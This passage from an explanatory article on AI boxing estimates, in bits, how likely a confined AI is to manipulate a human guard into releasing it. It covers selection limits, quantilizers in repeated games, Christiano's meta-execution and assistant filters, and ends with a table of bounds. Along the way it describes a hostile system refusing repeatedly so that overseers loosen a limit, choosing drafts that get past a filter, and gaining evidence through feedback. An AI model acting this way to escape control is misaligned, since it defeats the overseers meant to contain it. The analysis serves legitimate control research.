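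Choosing m is hard too, because the overseers know neither how many acceptable answers there are nor how many of them are dangerous. If the system says it can't find an answer, they may be tempted to lower m. If they divide m by ten after every refusal, four refusals bring it down from a billion to 100,000, and the limit on the chance that a dangerous answer is available rises from one in a million to 1%. After six refusals there is no limit. A hostile system could keep refusing until they had lowered m enough. Fischer suggests comparing several systems, or retraining one caught holding back, though capable systems might all hold back for the same reason. Even if m stays fixed, the system can choose whether to answer, which gives it up to one more bit per question.

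### When the bits add up

An evidence limit and a selection limit don't always combine. Suppose a writer who knows nothing about the guard produces 32 drafts, and a system with ten bits of evidence about the guard picks one. The system's chance of manipulating the guard is at most the lower of two limits, 32 times the writer's base rate and 2^10 × p0.

If the drafts depend on evidence about the guard, the bits in that evidence add to the selector's bits. If overseers give the writer ten bits about the guard, the share of drafts that would manipulate him can rise to 2^10 × p0. A selector that knows the guard perfectly can then multiply this by 32, which adds five bits. With 15 bits in total, the chance of manipulating him is at most 32,768 × p0. This bound requires the ten bits and the five bits to be caps, not averages.

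Selection can also build up over rounds of training. Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot using four bits of selection per round. At that rate, ten rounds of ideal selection would use 40 bits and could make a reply about a trillion times more likely. This isn't a firm limit on training, which also changes how a model behaves in situations it wasn't trained on.

MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. If any one of N answers could do the harm alone, the total chance of harm is at most N times the limit for a single answer. But the harm may instead come from a particular sequence, such as ten days of trades that together crash a market. A quantilizer that keeps the top 10% of trades each day makes each trade at most ten times more likely, but it can make the whole sequence ten billion times more likely. Overseers who fear a gradual manipulation have to apply the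 limit to the whole conversation.

### Making bad messages hard to find

Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, suggests measuring security by how hard it is to find an input that makes a person, or an AI system trained to imitate one, behave badly. Counting the bad inputs can be misleading, because a guard who gives way only to "please open the door" is much less secure than one who gives way to a billion sentences that nobody would ever think of.

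Christiano has tried to express this difficulty in bits. In his definition, a person makes up questions at random, by any harmless method that occurs to her. A question she would produce once in 2^20 attempts has a complexity of 20 bits, and someone drawing from her questions would need about a million draws to find it. He doubts that this is the right definition, but like the other limits on selection, it measures the factor by which a process has raised a message's probability above normal.

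Christiano has also guessed how hard it would be to find a message that manipulates a careful overseer who has been warned about manipulation. Someone who wrote a question every 30 seconds at work would produce about 200,000 a year. He would feel fairly safe assuming that 100 million random questions didn't include one that would turn the overseer, but unsafe assuming the same of 10^30. The easiest attack would then have a difficulty somewhere between 27 and 100 bits. This is one researcher's impression, but it concerns someone like the guard, which the flu reminders and political adverts do not. He thinks red teams could check the lower figure, and that slightly deliberate searching would find attacks ten to a thousand times as often as drawing at random.

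Christiano hopes that overseers can also multiply the difficulty of finding a manipulation. In his proposal, *meta-execution*, many copies of a reader share the work of understanding a message, and none of them sees all of it. Four readers might each see one word of "your brother forgave you" and answer questions about it, while others worked out what the sentence meant from their answers. An attacker would then have to find a message that led the readers to reconstruct the sentence for one another while they were trying not to. If each round made attacks a hundred times harder to find, four rounds would add about 27 bits. The readers must be fairly secure to begin with, because the method can't protect a reader whom random messages often manipulate.

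Dividing up a message makes some tasks harder, since a translator who sees one word at a time translates badly. Some attacks might also survive the division. A reader could find a bad argument persuasive at each step, again when he reviewed the steps, and again when he reviewed that review. However many rounds the overseers added, finding an attack would never be harder than finding such an argument. Christiano struggled to imagine a plainly wrong argument with this property. He later wrote that meta-execution can't work on its own, although he still found the general approach plausible. Overseers can hope to multiply the difficulty of finding an attack, but there is no working method for doing so yet.

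### Catching the message on its way

Overseers could have an AI assistant check each message before the guard reads it. Christiano argues that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as producing one. Suppose an attacker writes a thousand messages, predicts how the guard would react to each, and sends the most promising. An assistant that predicts equally well from the same information will expect the same reaction to that message and can warn the guard.

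A manipulative message is harder to defend against when it looks like part of an honest discussion. The attacker knows that the message was the most persuasive of a thousand, but the defender sees only that message and may be unable to tell whether it is persuasive because it is true. Christiano expects a series of such messages to reveal the attacker, since their errors would keep pushing in the same direction. But a guard who lets the system out after the first message won't see the rest of the series.

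Overseers can give the defender an advantage over a confined system by showing the defender the guard's file and keeping it from the system. However, the defender still has to be about as capable as the system, a requirement that information-theoretic boxing was supposed to remove. A filter that catches 99% of manipulative drafts also can't be assumed to cut the danger a hundredfold, because a hostile system with several drafts to choose from will pick one it expects the filter to miss. The limit should use the share of drafts that are manipulative and also get past the filter as its base rate.

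### Counting the bits that matter

Ten or thirty bits of evidence is very little for a system that is supposed to do useful work. The human genome takes about six billion bits to write down. If k is six billion, the limit of 2^k × p0 rules out nothing.

Hardly any of those bits are likely to help a system talk its way past a guard, so overseers would want to count only the relevant ones, but nobody can yet certify that count. Medical papers, for example, contain chemistry, but they also show how experts win arguments, what they fear and which results their colleagues admire. A limit on selection avoids this problem because it holds whatever the system has read. However, it needs a trusted writer, and a writer whose drafts include new cures would have to know nearly as much as the confined system.

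Even if overseers could count the relevant bits, the total could grow whenever they gave feedback on the system's work.

Suppose that p0 is 2^−40, or about one in a trillion, and that earlier answers don't change how the guard responds to later ones. Suppose also that the overseers have somehow established that the system starts with at most ten relevant bits. The chance that its first answer manipulates the guard is then at most 2^10 × 2^−40 = 2^−30, or about one in a billion. If the system gives 1,000 answers and learns only that it is still confined, the chance that at least one of them manipulates the guard is at most 1,000 times that, or about one in a million.

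If the overseers tell the system whether they accept each answer, its evidence can grow by one bit each time, and the limit for the next answer doubles. Over N answers, the total chance is at most

2^−30 × (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(N − 1)) = 2^−30 × (2^N − 1).

| What the system may do | Answers | Highest total chance |
|---|---|---|
| Write answers, with no feedback | 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| Write answers, with one bit of feedback each | 10 | about 1 in a million |
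| Write answers, with one bit of feedback each | 20 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Write answers, with one bit of feedback each | 30 | no limit |
| Choose among 32 drafts by a writer who knows nothing about the guard | 1,000 | about 1 in 34 million |

The last row holds even if the system gets unlimited feedback, as long as none of it reaches the writer. In the other rows, the overseers could wipe the system's memory after every answer. They could then judge its work and still allow 1,000 answers, but the system could no longer learn from its mistakes. All these figures depend on p0. If p0 is 1% instead of one in a trillion, there is no limit even on the first answer.
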